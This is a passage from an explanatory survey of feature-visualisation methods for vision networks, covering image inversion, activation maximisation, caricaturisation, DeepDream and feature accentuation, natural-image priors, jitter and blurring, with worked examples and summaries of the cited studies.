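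This suggests why the search missed it. The search stops at an image whose code is close to the target but not identical, especially under a strong penalty. If colour affects the deep code only slightly, an image of the wrong colour can be close enough. The learned inverter was trained on many examples and can exploit such slight effects. The two results are compatible because images with different colours and layouts can have nearly the same deep code and the same label, while the small remaining differences still identify the colour and rough position. The scrambled birds show changes that do not alter the network's decision, but they do not show that the information is absent from the code.

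Dosovitskiy and Brox found that the first fully connected layer holds almost all its information about the image in which units are active, rather than in their exact values. When they replaced every non-zero value with the same constant, the reconstruction hardly changed. Setting a random half of the values to zero did more damage.

### Reconstructions from newer encoders

Many current vision systems use transformers, which divide an image into square patches and compute a list of numbers for each patch. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) used learned inverters to compare transformer encoders. Each inverter was trained on 115,000 COCO photographs to minimize squared pixel error, while the encoder's weights stayed fixed.

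Allakhverdov and colleagues mainly compared SigLIP with SigLIP2, which has the same architecture. SigLIP learned only to match images with their captions, while SigLIP2 had additional training tasks, including writing captions and predicting hidden parts of an image. To score a reconstruction, they passed it and the original through an encoder and computed the cosine similarity of the two outputs. They did this separately with SigLIP2 and with CLIP, an earlier model that links images and text.

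SigLIP2's reconstructions scored higher at all four image resolutions under both judging encoders. The largest p-value, for 1,000 images, was about 0.0002. The difference is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but the p-values do not measure its size. The comparison also does not completely isolate the effect of the training tasks, because SigLIP was trained on English captions and SigLIP2 on a multilingual set. The scores depend on which image features the judging encoder captures, so they do not directly measure fine detail.

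Allakhverdov and colleagues found a similar pattern across other encoders, including DINOv2 and Segment Anything. Encoders trained on tasks about the image itself, such as outlining objects, generally gave better reconstructions than those trained only to match captions. Higher resolution also helped. These encoders also differ in size and training data, so this wider comparison is weaker evidence.

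The codes in these experiments contain at least as many numbers as the images. At a resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, SigLIP computes 768 numbers for each of 14 by 14 patches, or 150,528, which is also the number of pixel values in the image. The argument that a code of 1,000 numbers must leave most of the image undetermined therefore does not apply. The reconstructions were still imperfect, because an encoder can map different images to similar codes even when the codes are as long as the images.

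These codes retain colour information in an orderly form. Allakhverdov and colleagues swapped the red and blue channels in 1,024 photographs and computed the codes before and after. They looked for a single matrix that turns the 768 numbers of any patch into those of the swapped version. They allowed only orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths and angles, and required that applying the matrix twice restore the original, as a colour swap does. They then applied the matrix to the codes of new photographs and reconstructed images from the results. These images looked almost identical to reconstructions of photographs whose colours they had swapped directly.

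The inverter had not seen this manipulation during training, so it had not learned to produce the swap. A matrix without the two restrictions had nearly the same properties, which indicates that these properties describe the code and were not merely imposed on it. A similar linear operation added plausible colours to greyscale photographs of skin, grass and sky, whose colours are predictable.

### Which of the early findings still hold?

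The claim that early layers preserve an image almost completely has held up, and newer experiments strengthen it. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added random noise to the codes of 64 ImageNet photographs before inverting them, using VGG19 (a close relative of VGG-16), DINOv2 and CLIP. They defined a code's representation size as the largest amount of noise from which the search could still recover the photograph, measured by the correlation distance (1 minus the correlation) between the original and noisy codes. They counted a recovery as successful if the correlation distance between the original and rebuilt pixels was below 0.1.

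In VGG19, the average size was 0.81 at the first convolutional layer and still 0.73 at the start of the third block of layers. At a distance of 0.7, the noise has about ten times the variance of the code. Recovery is possible because many numbers in these layers depend on the same few pixels, so errors in individual numbers largely cancel. DINOv2's lower and middle layers behaved similarly.

The search used a deep image prior, an untrained network whose structure favours coherent pictures, which could have removed some of the noise by itself. Onoo and colleagues tested this by adding noise directly to the photographs and leaving out VGG19. The size was 0.32, so the prior accounts for part of the effect but not most of it. The prior may also partly explain why images of pure noise had a size of zero at every layer, since it tends not to produce noise.

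Most convolutional classifiers also lose detail gradually with depth. In VGG19 the representation size fell to 0.40 in the fourth block and 0.11 in the fifth, with large variation between photographs. The representation size was larger for correctly classified photographs than for misclassified ones, especially in the later layers, though this comparison used only eight of each. For CLIP the search was unstable and often returned a picture of one uniform colour, but a failed search does not show that the code lacks the information.

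Depth itself may not be the cause. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that rebuilding a whole image mixes the effects of all the layers in between with those of the prior. In nine ImageNet classifiers, they instead measured how much of each layer's own input a simple linear decoder could recover from that layer's output. Among layers whose filters cover more than one position, the recoverable share of the variance fell from nearly 100% at the first to between 10% and 40% at the last in seven of the networks, including AlexNet and VGG16. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 66%, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose again at the end.

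How much a layer has to compress its input was a better predictor of the recoverable share. This compression is measured as the number of independent directions that contain 98% of the input's variance, divided by the number of output channels. Four similar layers in ResNet50 had recoverable shares of 52%, 85%, 52% and 38%. The second layer's share was higher because its input was simpler, so it had only about half as much to compress as the others. Layers that did not need to compress their input lost almost nothing, however deep they were.

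Training for classification explains less of the loss than the early pictures might suggest. Spiridonov and colleagues replaced the trained weights of each layer with random ones and found that the recoverable share of the image changed little on average. The trained weights preserved slightly less than random weights in most networks and slightly more in a few. Weights trained specifically for reconstruction preserved more than either. Dosovitskiy and Brox had found the same advantage in AlexNet. When they also adjusted its weights to improve reconstruction, they could rebuild images almost perfectly from the fifth convolutional layer, and much better than before from the fully connected ones. The architecture can therefore preserve much more of the image than it does when trained to classify.

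The finding that rebuilt images contain scrambled and repeated parts is harder to apply to newer models. Those parts appeared in images rebuilt from fully connected layers, whose codes have no grid of positions. The recent studies of transformers inverted codes that still have a separate list of numbers for each patch, which makes it much easier to put each part back in its place. Their good reconstructions do not show that a single vector summarizing the whole image, such as the one CLIP compares with a caption, would preserve the layout equally well.

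## How does the same method produce a prototype for a prediction?

Mahendran and Vedaldi make prototypes with the same search that they use to rebuild images. They keep the penalties on unnatural images and the gradient steps, and change only the loss. For a reconstruction, the loss is the distance between the new image's code and a stored code Φ₀. For a prototype, they replace that distance with an inner product:

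loss = − ⟨Φ(x), Φ₀⟩ / Z

The inner product multiplies each component of Φ(x) by the corresponding component of Φ₀ and adds up the results. Z is a positive constant that sets the scale. The loss has a minus sign, so the search minimises it by finding an image with a large inner product.

Φ₀ is now a list of weights instead of a code to match. To maximise one unit, such as the "tree frog" score, Mahendran and Vedaldi give that unit a weight of 1 and every other component a weight of 0. The inner product then equals that unit's response.

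The two losses are closely related, because expanding the squared distance gives

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² = ‖Φ(x)‖² − 2⟨Φ(x), Φ₀⟩ + ‖Φ₀‖²

The last term is constant. The middle term contains the inner product, so inversion also favours images that make this product large. But the first term grows with the length of the new code and keeps the search from overshooting Φ₀. The prototype loss lacks that term, so it keeps falling as the response rises, and only the penalties and the limit on pixel values constrain the search.

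Mahendran and Vedaldi use object detectors based on HOG, the hand-designed edge descriptor, to show why the choice of loss matters. Such a detector has a template w for each category and scores an image by the inner product of w and the image's HOG code. Vondrick and colleagues had made pictures of these templates by inverting them as if they were codes. But a template contains negative weights, for edges that count against the category, and HOG codes have no negative components. Vondrick and colleagues set the negative weights to zero, but even then usually no image had a code that exactly matched the template. Maximising the detector's score avoids this problem and uses both the positive and negative weights. The resulting pictures showed finer detail in parts such as a bicycle wheel, while the inverted templates had stronger and straighter edges.

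### Three tasks in one framework

Inversion, activation maximisation and caricaturisation differ in the target, the loss and the starting image.

| Task | Target Φ₀ | Loss | Starting image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | The code of a reference image, Φ(x₀) | ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² | Noise |
| Activation maximisation | 1 for the chosen unit, 0 for all others | −⟨Φ(x), Φ₀⟩ / Z | Noise |
| Caricaturisation | The reference code with negative values set to 0 | −⟨Φ(x), Φ₀⟩ / ‖Φ₀‖² | The reference image x₀ |

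For activation maximisation, Mahendran and Vedaldi found no single constant Z that suited every network, because units in different networks have very different ranges. So they set Z to Mρ², where M is the unit's highest response to any photograph in ImageNet's validation set and ρ is the width of the patch that the unit depends on.

In caricaturisation, the weights come from the reference image. If its code is (3, −1, 0.5), the weights are (3, 0, 0.5), so the search gives the most weight to the first component, a little to the third, and none to the second. The loss starts at −1 because the inner product equals ‖Φ₀‖². A loss of −2 means the weighted response has doubled.

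The starting image can be chosen separately from the loss. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) separates the positive and negative contributions to a unit's response in a given image and exaggerates each set on its own. The same objective can be run from noise or from the image. The paper calls the version that starts from noise "inversion", although its loss contains an inner product and so resembles activation maximisation in the 2016 framework. The loss also multiplies the inner product by the cosine of the angle between the code and the target, which encourages the code to point in the target's direction as well as to grow.

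### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a network computes x₁ + x₂. The reference image is (3, 1), so its code is 4. A simple penalty, k(x₁² + x₂²), replaces the natural-image prior.

Inversion minimises

(x₁ + x₂ − 4)² / 16 + k(x₁² + x₂²)

Both pixels have the same effect on this expression, so in the best image they have the same value, t. The expression becomes (t − 2)²/4 + 2kt², which is smallest at t = 2/(1 + 8k). As k approaches 0, the result approaches (2, 2), whose code is 4. The search does not recover (3, 1), because the code is only the sum of the pixels, and (2, 2) has the lowest penalty of all images with that sum. At k = 0.125 the result is (1, 1), whose code is only 2, because the reduction in the penalty is larger than the mismatch it causes.

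Activation maximisation, with Z set to 1, minimises

−(x₁ + x₂) + k(x₁² + x₂²)

If both pixels equal t, this is −2t + 2kt², which is smallest at t = 1/(2k). At k = 0.125, the result is (4, 4), with a response of 8, twice that of the reference image.

| Penalty strength k | Reconstruction | Response | Prototype | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| 0.25 | (0.67, 0.67) | 1.33 | (2, 2) | 4 |
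| 0.125 | (1, 1) | 2 | (4, 4) | 8 |
| 0.01 | (1.85, 1.85) | 3.70 | (50, 50) | 100 |

The target for the reconstruction is the reference response of 4, and a weaker penalty brings the reconstruction's response closer to it. The prototype has no target, so its response may be weaker or stronger than the reference's, depending on the penalty, and it grows without limit as k approaches 0. Doubling Z has the same effect on the prototype as doubling k. The strength of a prototype's response therefore depends on the search settings as well as on the unit.

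Caricaturisation starts at (3, 1), and its loss pushes both pixels up equally. Without a penalty, the image changes to (4, 2) and then to (5, 3), where the response is 8. The first pixel is still brighter than the second by 2, although the code does not record this difference. A caricature can therefore keep details of the reference image that a reconstruction from noise would lose. In this simple case, a penalty would eventually make the two pixels equal, but in a deep network the search can settle in different local minima, so the starting image can still affect the result.

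In real models, a prototype can also produce a much larger response than a natural image does, and it need not be typical of the images that normally cause that response. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) studied a model that predicts brain activity from the internal codes of other networks. They searched for images that maximise the predicted activity of the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. These images produced about four times the predicted activity of a photograph of a face. Bladon and Bent regard them as adversarial "super-stimuli", not as standard examples of a face.

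The fourfold increase is the model's prediction, not a measurement of the brain. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) applied activation maximisation to similar models of the human visual cortex. It reports that the images reliably drove activity in the targeted regions of real brains, in both low-level and high-level visual areas and across subjects.

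### Maximising a class

To produce a prototype of a predicted class, the method usually maximises the class score rather than the probability, because the probability can also rise when other scores fall. Suppose a classifier has two classes with scores of 2 and 0, so the first class has a probability of about 88%. Raising its score to 5 increases the probability to 99.3%, but so does lowering the other score to −3. Maximising the probability could therefore produce an image that merely lacks signs of the other class.

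In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues report that, in their experience, optimising scores gave better pictures than optimising probabilities, but they are unsure why. The step that turns scores into probabilities may make the search harder. They tried an equivalent formula for the probability that is generally easier to optimise, but it seemed no better than using the probability directly. They consider the probability a very principled target when it is combined with a strong learned prior.

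Mahendran and Vedaldi generated images that maximised the scores for classes such as "black swan", "goose" and "tree frog" in AlexNet, VGG-M and VGG-16. They could easily identify parts of the right animal, or several whole animals, but the parts were scrambled. The VGG-16 images again tended to contain large objects, and they showed the pattern of a bird's feathers and the rough skin of a frog. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the class scores are highly invariant to pose and to whether some parts are hidden.

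Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) argue in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* that the search itself also causes repeated parts. A step that raises the "ostrich" score both strengthens the ostriches already in the image and adds fragments of new ones, and the gradient does not separate the two changes. Nguyen and colleagues therefore began with heavy smoothing, which produced one blurred object in the middle, and then updated the central pixels more often than those near the edges. Their images contained far fewer duplicates. This shows that a high score does not require repeated parts, but the single central object also reflects a preference they built into the search.

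Class prototypes can reveal an unwanted association. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, made images for the "dumbbell" class of a Google classifier. The dumbbells in these images had a weightlifter's muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggest that the training photographs may never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The images alone do not establish how much the classifier's score for a real photograph depends on the arm. One could test that by removing the arm from photographs and measuring the change in the score.

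Activation maximisation also works on newer architectures. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) applied it to three convolutional classifiers and a transformer, ViT-B/16, running each search for 1,000 steps. All four models produced red and black spots for "ladybug", orange and black wing patterns for "monarch butterfly", and yellow-green clusters for "pineapple". MobileNet, the smallest, tended to repeat small objects, while the transformer produced more diffuse images without clear outlines. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute these differences to architecture, but the models also range from about 4 million to 86 million parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

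*Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) describes prototypes for classes of tissue and cancer. The researchers used UNI, a transformer for pathology images, and trained only a final layer to compute the class scores. They caution that the pictures depend on the network, the layer and the settings of the search, and are not "faithful reconstructions of internal decision mechanisms". To save computing time, they made the pictures from only one of the five models in their five-fold test, so they did not compare prototypes across models.

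A class prototype does not explain why the network assigned the class to one particular photograph. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) gets closer to explaining a single prediction by identifying the neurons that contributed to it and then searching for an image that maximises the sum of their activations. In the 2016 framework, these neurons all have a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. The resulting image represents the features behind that prediction, provided that the first step has identified the right neurons.

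### Maximising channels and directions

The target can also be part of an intermediate layer, such as a single neuron or a channel. A single neuron's response depends on one patch of the image. For a channel, the search combines the responses of one filter at every position, so it favours a picture that repeats the same pattern in many places. Olah and colleagues used channels for most of their pictures. Zhu and Cangelosi do the equivalent for a transformer. They choose one of the numbers in each patch's code and combine its values across all patches.

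Intermediate units are harder to interpret than classes because they have no label. Mahendran and Vedaldi show the first few filters of each layer instead of choosing the clearest ones. In VGG-M, the first layer's filters respond to coloured edges and blobs, while filters in later layers produce complex patterns. Some of these patterns resemble objects or their parts, but few have an obvious meaning. Mahendran and Vedaldi suspect that a meaning may require several units together.

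The same inner product can represent a combination of units. Any list of weights defines a direction in the space of possible codes, and a single unit is a direction with one non-zero weight. Olah and colleagues added a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron and obtained a black and white mosaic. They found that random directions are sometimes interpretable, but less often than individual neurons.

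Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used prototypes of directions to check what concept detectors had learned. For each of 148 concepts, they trained a linear classifier on ResNet50's codes for 50 images with the concept and 50 without it. The classifier's weights gave a direction v. Starting from noise, they then looked for an image that maximises

Φ(x) · v / ‖Φ(x)‖

Dividing by the length of the code means that the code has to point in the direction of v, because making every response larger is not enough to raise the score.

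To find out how much such detectors depend on the background, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected images that each detector had wrongly classified as containing its concept, then trained a second detector to recognise these false positives. The second detectors had seen no examples of the concept, but they still identified it in new images with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary detectors and 50% for guessing. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned the intended concept.

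For "car", the second detector's prototype showed road and vegetation, as the first one's had. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then removed from the first direction everything it shared with the second, and the road and vegetation became much less prominent in the image. This is better evidence than a single prototype, because a known change to the target produced a matching change in the image.

The prototypes did not reveal every fault. For concepts such as "building", the detectors often relied on the upper corners of a photograph, possibly because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found this reliance by mapping the regions that influenced the detectors, and they note that it is hard to detect with other visualisation methods.

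### Why one unit may need several images

A unit may respond to images that look very different from one another. A "grocery store" score, for example, has to be high for rows of fruit, a cashier's desk and a shop front seen from the car park. Nguyen and colleagues call these different kinds of image "facets". They argue that an ordinary search does not specify which facet to produce, so different parts of one picture may end up showing different facets. For "bell pepper", the result can be an unnatural mixture of red and green peppers.

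Different random starts do not reliably solve this problem. Mahendran and Vedaldi tried four for each of several units, and one unit produced four variants of a vehicle's wheel. Erhan and colleagues, however, had usually obtained the same pattern from every start. Nguyen and colleagues therefore choose the starting images systematically, in four steps:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class through the network and store the 4,096 numbers from its second fully connected layer for each one.
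2. Reduce each code to 50 numbers, then place it on a two-dimensional map where similar codes are close together.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the pixels of the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, and start activation maximisation from that blurred average.

All ten searches have the same target and differ only in the starting image. For "bell pepper", the results included one red pepper on a white background, several red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For "movie theater", they included rows of seats inside and the front of the building by day and by night. Averages of 15 photographs worked better than single photographs or averages of 50, 100 or 200.

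Nguyen and colleagues also applied the method to units in intermediate layers. For each unit, they used the 1,000 validation images, or image patches, that activated it most strongly. They found several facets at every level, and more in the higher layers.

Some facets of the "grocery store" score looked like rows of fruit, and the network classified two of them more confidently as "custard apple" and "fig" than as "grocery store". Many training photographs in the "grocery store" class also show only fruit, so they are ambiguous in the same way. A prototype can therefore raise the score of its class without making that class the network's most likely prediction.

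The blurred averages supply the search with colours and a rough layout from real photographs, so the results depend on the training images as well as on the unit. The method always makes as many pictures as the researcher requests, so ten pictures are not evidence that a unit has ten distinct facets.

Olah and colleagues say this approach has had limited success and propose a different one. They compute several images at once and add a term to the objective that makes them differ. For each image, they measure how strongly every pair of channels is active at the same positions, and penalise images with similar measurements.

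In one case, a single computed image suggested that a unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. With the added term, some of the images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit largely supported this reading, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, so its images did not represent one coherent idea. Olah and colleagues warn that the added term can introduce irrelevant details, because the images have to differ in some way.

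### Caricatures and DeepDream

Caricaturisation shows what a whole layer detects in a given photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi used each layer of VGG-M to caricature their photograph of a red fox. The first layers only made the colours more intense. The second convolutional layer exaggerated long, straight structures, the fourth exaggerated round ones, and the fifth exaggerated the fox's head. The fully connected layers produced mixtures of fox heads, including some in the background, where the photograph had none.

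Mahendran and Vedaldi took the idea from DeepDream, the method that Mordvintsev and colleagues had presented in 2015. DeepDream also starts from a photograph and strengthens whatever a chosen layer detects. Its objective is the sum of the squares of all the layer's responses, Σ Φᵢ(x)². The gradient of this sum is

2 Σ Φᵢ(x) ∇Φᵢ(x)

A component with a response of 3 therefore has three times the weight of one with a response of 1. Caricaturisation uses similar weights but fixes them at the start, whereas in DeepDream they change with the image. If part of a cloud slightly resembles a bird, the first steps strengthen the resemblance. The bird-like features then respond more strongly and gain more weight in the next steps, until a detailed bird appears.

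The results depend on the layer, the photograph and the training data. Lower layers tend to add strokes and simple ornaments, and higher layers add whole objects. One network, trained mostly on pictures of animals, turned clouds into animals. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas. These pictures give an impression of how complex a layer's features are, but they are poor evidence about what the network originally detected in the photograph, because a very weak initial response can grow into a prominent object.

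### Feature Accentuation

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) presents a method that exaggerates a chosen feature in a photograph while keeping the rest recognisable. For example, a photograph of an iguana raises several class scores in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier. A heatmap can mark the regions that matter for each score but does not show what the network detects there. A prototype made from noise shows what raises the score in general but may be hard to relate to the iguana.

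The search starts from the photograph x₀ and maximises

f(τ(x)) − λ ‖Φ(τ(x)) − Φ(τ(x₀))‖

The first term is the response of the chosen feature f, as in activation maximisation. The second measures how far the image's code in an early layer has moved from the photograph's, much like the loss in inversion. The constant λ sets their relative weight. The transformation τ is a random crop with added noise, and at each step the search applies the same crop to both images before comparing their codes.

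The researchers tried measuring the distance in pixels, but this produced faint patterns across the whole image, which pixel distance penalizes only lightly. For example, a uniform image with every pixel at 100 has a root-mean-square difference of 4 from one with every pixel at 104. An image with alternating stripes of 100 and 104 differs from either by only about 2.8, because half of the pixels are identical. But the stripes look more different to a person, and they also produce a very different code in the network's early layers, where many filters respond to edges. Measuring the distance in such a layer therefore discourages faint patterns while still allowing larger changes to the relevant objects. In a much deeper layer, the penalty is too weak and new objects appear across the picture.

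At each step, the method averages the objective over 16 random crops, which range from small parts of the image to almost all of it. Small crops sharpen the details, but using only small crops fills the image with tiny spurious objects. The method also represents the image as a sum of waves and gives more weight to the broad waves than to the fine ones. Changing the pixels directly instead produced noise like that in adversarial examples. The steps also have to be smaller than in a search that starts from noise, or the first few can move the image too far from the photograph to return.

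If λ is very large, the photograph does not visibly change, and if λ is very small, the result looks the same as with no penalty. To find the useful range, the researchers exaggerated the second-highest class score in 50 random photographs. The range differed between InceptionV1 and another classifier, VGG11, but varied much less between photographs. One can therefore use the same λ for many images with a given network and layer.

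A visible change does not prove that the original photograph contained the feature. When the researchers accentuated the "school bus" score in the iguana photograph, parts of the picture came to resemble a school bus, although the original photograph had strongly lowered that score. A photograph that already shows the feature perfectly may hardly change, so the size of the change does not measure the network's original response.

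To address this, the method covers the regions that did not contribute to the response in the original photograph. It takes a heatmap from any existing technique and converts each value u into an opacity:

opacity = (u − a) / (b − a)

The mask fully hides regions where the heatmap value is below a and fully shows regions where it is above b. Both thresholds are percentiles of the heatmap values across many photographs. Because every photograph uses the same thresholds, the mask can hide a whole picture or reveal all of it. Scaling each heatmap separately would produce some bright regions even for a photograph without the feature. Errors in the heatmap carry over to the mask.

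The researchers used masked accentuations to study classification errors. A network had classified a barber's shop as a truck, and accentuating the "truck" score turned a wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck. It had also classified a photograph of archery as a chainsaw, and accentuation turned the arrows' orange tips into the handle and their grey shafts into the blade. These explanations are plausible and specific enough to test, for instance by covering the curtain and measuring the "truck" score again.

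As a control, the researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. The accentuations no longer moved towards the intended bird species, and with enough random layers the photograph stopped changing. The pictures therefore depend on what the network has learned. The researchers also report that InceptionV1 processes accentuated images much like natural ones.

The penalty that keeps the image close to the photograph also limits what the method can find. The researchers acknowledge that the image may have to differ more from the photograph to expose a misleading feature. A search that starts from noise is less constrained, but its result may have no clear connection to the photograph.

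## What does a generic natural-image prior add?

A generic prior supplies low-level properties of photographs that a classifier's deeper codes no longer determine. A network can recognise a fox without recording the exact brightness of every patch of fur, but a reconstruction needs a value for every pixel. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore restrict the search, as far as simple rules allow, to images that resemble photographs. They add that people apply these networks to natural images and have comparatively little interest in how the networks behave on other images.

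The prior cannot recover details that the code has lost, so it replaces them with whatever best fits its assumption. If a code does not determine the pattern on a wall, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels will produce a plain wall, even if the photograph showed patterned wallpaper.

Different priors can give different pictures of the same detector. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest that HOGgle's pictures of object detectors had straighter edges than their own because HOGgle used a restricted dictionary of patterns computed from natural images, while their prior assumed only smoothness. The two methods also had different objectives, so the priors may not fully explain the difference.

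Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, calls a natural-image prior a "pre-interpretation" because it expresses the network's internal state in terms of natural images before anyone looks at the result. Offert suggests showing many images instead of one where people need an intuitive picture, but does not consider this a general solution.

### Accurate codes, unnatural images

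Weakening the prior can produce an image that matches a deep code better but barely resembles a photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded from this in 2015 that AlexNet has strong "non-natural confounders", meaning images that look nothing like a photograph but have nearly the same code as one.

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) reports the same problem for class probabilities. The search started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and followed the gradient without a prior. It quickly produced unrecognisable images that the network classified with over 99.99% confidence. Adding simple constraints made the images more recognisable.

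The unrecognisable images still contain information about the network. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) note that fine, noisy patterns appear less often in networks that resist adversarial examples. The noise therefore depends partly on the network, and a prior that removes the noise hides this dependence.

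### Are the images more natural and easier to read?

Mahendran and Vedaldi tested in 2016 whether their prior made reconstructions statistically more like photographs. For 100 ImageNet photographs and their AlexNet reconstructions, they made histograms of the differences between neighbouring pixels and compared each photograph's histogram with its reconstruction's by histogram intersection. This measure adds up the smaller of the two shares in each range of differences. For example, if 70% of the differences in a photograph are small, 20% medium and 10% large, and the shares in its reconstruction are 40%, 30% and 30%, the intersection is 40 + 20 + 10 = 70%.

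The best match came from a weak prior for shallow layers and a stronger one for intermediate layers. The strength of the prior made little difference for the deepest layers. This test is not fully independent of the method, because the prior directly penalises the differences that the histograms count. It does show that too strong a penalty makes reconstructions from shallow layers less natural, probably because it removes detail that the code had preserved.

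Mahendran and Vedaldi then showed 13 people pairs of reconstructions and asked them to choose the one "whose content is more easily understood". The participants were unfamiliar with this line of research, and some with computer vision altogether. Both reconstructions in a pair came from the same photograph and the same AlexNet layer, but they were made with different settings (no prior, a weak prior with C = 100, or a strong prior with C = 1). The study used 25 photographs and four layers (the first pooling layer, the third convolutional layer, the last pooling layer and the class scores). Mahendran and Vedaldi discarded each person's first five votes as practice.

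At every layer, participants preferred at least a weak prior to none, and for very deep layers they clearly preferred the strong one. This supports using a strong prior where the histograms could not distinguish between the settings. But participants judged only how readable the pictures were, so they could also have preferred a prior that replaced a confusing detail with a clear but wrong one.

### Where do the green areas come from?

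Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute the large green areas in many deep reconstructions to the networks, because the prior treats all colour channels equally. The formulas support this. Swapping an image's red and green channels leaves both penalties unchanged, so the prior cannot favour green over red. The random starting image does not favour green either. The 2015 version adds the average ImageNet image back before displaying a result, but this shifts the colours of every reconstruction in the same way, so it cannot explain why only some have green areas. The remaining source of the preference is the loss, which depends on the network.

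The 2015 penalty on extreme pixel values raises each colour value to the sixth power separately, so it favours greys over pure colours, whether red, green or blue. A pixel vector of length B has a penalty of B⁶ if it lies entirely in one channel. If the same length is spread equally over the three channels, each value is B/√3 and the penalty is 3 · (B/√3)⁶ = B⁶/9. The 2016 formula removes this bias because it depends only on the length of the vector, but green areas still appeared.

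However, the argument does not show that the code records green. Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered the right colours from AlexNet's deep codes, so when the search ends at a wrong colour, the strong prior has probably allowed a less accurate match. The penalty on neighbouring pixels then favours a wide, uniform area of that colour. If so, the network is the reason the colour is green, and the prior helps explain why a wrong colour remains and why it covers so much of the picture.

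Dosovitskiy and Brox studied only AlexNet, whereas one of the clearest green examples, a reconstruction of the red fox, came from VGG-16. Training the same architecture on photographs with their red and green channels swapped would be a more direct test. If the green comes from the network, those areas should turn red.

Colour saturation also depends on the architecture. VGG-16 has no layers that normalise its input, so increasing an image's contrast also increases the responses, and the limit on pixel values has to stop the search from raising the contrast indefinitely. Mahendran and Vedaldi cite the missing normalisation as the cause of both the highly saturated colours in the prototypes of VGG-16's convolutional units and the washed-out colours in those of its classes.

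### Random shifts and other transformations

Jitter, the random shift before each pass through the network, adds no penalty for unnatural images. Instead, the search minimises the average loss over many positions:

R_α(x) + R_TV(x) + C · E_τ[ ℓ(Φ(jitter(x; τ)), Φ₀) ]

Here ℓ is the loss, τ is a horizontal and vertical shift, and E_τ is the average over all permitted shifts. The search draws one new shift at each step rather than computing the full average. Each component of τ is a whole number from 0 to T − 1, where T is about a quarter of the layer's stride. The stride is the distance in pixels between the image patches that neighbouring values in the layer depend on. In AlexNet, this allows no shift for the first convolutional layer, up to 3 pixels for the third, and up to 7 for the fully connected layers.

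Jitter helps because the early layers sample the image at intervals. AlexNet's first filters move 4 pixels at a time, so without jitter each pixel always has the same position relative to the grid of filter positions. Some pixels may then receive consistently larger gradients than their neighbours. Jitter changes each pixel's relative position between steps, so these differences partly cancel. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's prototypes of AlexNet's "tree frog" class, jitter produced larger and crisper structures.

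Averaging over positions also discourages patterns that raise a unit's response only in exact alignment. Suppose that stripes one pixel wide change the response by +1 in one position and by −1 when they move by a pixel. Their average effect is zero, so adding them doesn't help the search. A broad edge that raises the response has almost the same effect in both positions, so adding it still helps.

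Later methods also rotate, rescale or crop the image, or add noise to it. According to Fel and colleagues, deeper networks generally need more of these transformations, and stronger ones. They count about a dozen in the method of *Feature Visualization*, which was enough for networks such as VGG, but they report that this method fails on modern architectures however many transformations one applies. Using transformations also assumes that the unit still responds to the transformed image. If a unit depends on exact size or position, strong transformations could hide this.

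### Blurring and its alternatives

Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours, which weakens fine patterns more than broad ones. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* describes a search that applied a very slight blur, with a radius of 0.3 pixels, after every gradient step. The effect compounds over many steps. If each blur preserved 98% of a fine pattern and 99.99% of a broad one, 200 steps would leave less than 2% of the fine pattern but 98% of the broad one. A fine pattern can therefore persist only if the gradient keeps restoring it.

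The same search also shrank all pixel values slightly at each step and set the weakest fifth of the pixels to zero. The strength of the shrinking and blurring did not depend on the step size, so smaller gradient steps would have made the prior stronger relative to the network's influence, even with the prior's settings unchanged.

Blurring smooths edges as well as noise, so it also removes fine detail that the network uses. Fel and colleagues describe two ways to reduce this problem. One is to use a bilateral filter, which preserves edges better than an ordinary blur because it mainly mixes neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The other is to smooth the gradient instead of the image. Fine patterns then grow more slowly, but they can still appear if the gradient consistently reinforces them.

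*Feature Visualization* follows the second approach by representing the image as a sum of waves. The Fourier transform F converts an image into a list of complex numbers, one for each wave, and its inverse F⁻¹ converts them back. The search changes a list z and computes the image as

x = F⁻¹(z ⊙ w)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The weights w are larger for broad waves than for fine ones. If a broad wave has a weight of 10 and a fine wave a weight of 1, the same change in z alters the broad wave ten times as much. As long as no weight is zero, the search can still reach any image. The weights only make smooth images easier to reach.

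### An untrained generator

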